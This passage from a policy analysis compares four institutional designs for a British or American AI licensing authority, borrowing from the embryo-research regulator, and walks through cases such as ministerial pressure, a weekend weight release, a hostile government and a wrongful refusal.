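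The licensing body does worst, and basing the threshold in its act on a more sophisticated measure would not necessarily help. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

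Ritchie and colleagues suggest a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest. That would keep up with bigger training runs but still miss many distilled models. An act would last longer if it prohibited a dangerous ability, as the 1990 act prohibits an outcome, and let the licensing body decide which models to test for it.

### A minister presses for approval of a domestic champion

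A domestic company wants to launch a hosted model. Examiners estimate a 2% chance that it exceeds the risk limit, twice the chance the rules allow, but the minister wants it approved.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | Minister | The same day | Minister, or a court if somebody sues |
| Arm's-length body | Board, unless the minister loosens the limit for everyone | Normal timetable, or about a month for a new limit | Parliament can reject the new limit, and the body can suspend the model |
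| Commission | Commissioners | Normal timetable | Commission, by suspending the model |
| Licensing body | Licence committee, unless Parliament changes the limit | Normal timetable, or at least two months for a new limit | The body, by suspending the licence |

The ministry unit fails in this case because the person applying the pressure also makes the decision. Under the arm's-length body, the minister can still get their way, but only in public and for every developer at once. This is harder still under the licensing body, because the minister needs a vote.

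That protection is strongest when the limit is something anyone can count. Nobody can argue that a 16-day embryo is 13 days old, but an estimate of 2% can fall when examiners under pressure repeat a trial. The commission is the most independent of the minister but not of the company, which could persuade three commissioners to relax the rule without a vote by any elected politician.

### Weights due for publication over a weekend

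On Friday evening a developer announces that it will publish a covered model's weights on Sunday. The authority has not finished testing the model.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | Minister | Within hours | Minister or a court |
| Arm's-length body | An official on duty | Within hours | Board or a court |
| Commission | The chair, if the statute allows it, otherwise a quorum | Hours for the chair, perhaps days for a quorum | Full commission or a court |
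| Licensing body | Nobody needs to, since publication without a licence is already illegal | Immediately | Licence committee, by granting a licence |

The default rule matters more here than the legal form. Any of the other designs could require approval before a developer publishes weights, as the licensing body does. Without that rule, a release can be stopped only if an official is available, has the power to act and has enough evidence to use it.

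The main problem under the draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would be evidence. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and that it would cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. A judge can hear an emergency request on a Saturday, but unfinished tests would probably not meet that standard. None of these designs would stop an employee willing to break the law.

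### A new government hostile to the authority

A party wins an election after promising to scrap the authority.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | Minister | One day | The next government, starting again |
| Arm's-length body | Minister for its policy, Parliament for its existence | About a month for policy, several months for abolition | Parliament, by rejecting the policy or refusing to pass the act |
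| Commission | Parliament, or the government through appointments | Several months by act, just over four years by filling three seats | Parliament |
| Licensing body | Parliament | Several months | Parliament |

In Britain, no legal form can protect an authority from a determined Commons majority for long. The HFEA survived two attempts to abolish it, but the governments behind them wanted to reorganise regulation, not legalise what the act forbids. Parties also usually let MPs vote according to conscience on embryo research, which makes it harder for a government to use its majority, but they might not do so for a multibillion-pound industry.

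A hostile government could also leave the authority in place but deny it money or members. The first three designs would then allow models to be released by default, while the licensing body would hold back every new model until the government restored it or openly repealed the ban.

### A wrongful refusal that costs a firm its lead

The authority blocks a hosted model, and three weeks later the developer proves that the examiners' test was faulty. A competitor has meanwhile launched a similar product.

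| Design | Who can reverse the refusal | How fast | Who can correct a second error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | Minister | Days, if the minister admits the mistake | A court, on legality, in months |
| Arm's-length body | Board | A few weeks | A court, on legality, in months |
| Commission | Commissioners, in a second vote | A few weeks | A court, on legality, in months |
| Licensing body | Members who took no part in the refusal | Weeks with a strict deadline, otherwise many months | A court, on points of law, in months |

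The licensing body has the fairest procedure because people new to the case rehear it, and they are more willing to overturn a decision they didn't make. But the HFEA describes its own appeals as costly and close to a court case, and says they can take many months. A developer could lose its lead in six weeks, so a rehearing would need a deadline of perhaps 14 days, and the developer could offer the model to a limited group of customers in the meantime. A five-member commission would find it hard to copy this procedure, since few or none of its members would be new to the case.

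No design restores the developer's lost lead. The state could pay compensation, but a six-week delay might cost Anthropic around $390 million, several times the yearly budget of an authority with 300 specialists. An authority that had to pay such sums would be afraid to refuse anything. Compensation makes more sense when officials have acted in bad faith.

### How the answers change in the United States

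| Design | Fails in Britain when | Fails in the United States when |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit | The minister is the source of the error | The president is the source of the error |
| Arm's-length body | The minister's policy is vague, or board members want another appointment | The president is willing to dismiss its leaders over one case |
| Commission | It sets a limit that voters reject | The president replaces its members and controls its rules |
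| Licensing body | Technology outgrows the act and Parliament is busy | Technology outgrows the act and Congress and the president disagree |

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the leaders of all four bodies. The commission loses the most, because it depends on its members' independence and has no outside limit on their decisions. The arm's-length body keeps a little more protection, because a court could set aside a decision that contradicted its published policy, although the president could change that policy.

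Limits set by statute are harder for an American president to remove than for a British prime minister. A prime minister can usually change the law through a Commons majority, but a president may face a Congress controlled by the other party. This makes the American licensing body safer from a hostile government but slower to cover a dangerous small model. The president could still tell the body not to enforce the law, and few people would be able to sue.

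Congress would first have to pass such an act. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. President Trump prefers "self-policing" and in September signed a largely voluntary accord with AI executives, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a mandatory power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

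Representative Pramila Jayapal would give Congress a much larger role. Congress would approve charters for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve them for smaller companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would last ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. In Britain's embryo law, politicians set the limits but leave individual applicants to the authority. Having Congress judge the largest applicants itself would probably encourage those companies to lobby for their own charters.

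An American licensing body would also need legislators to revisit the subject regularly. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. If several committees share responsibility for the limits, each could leave the next update to the others.
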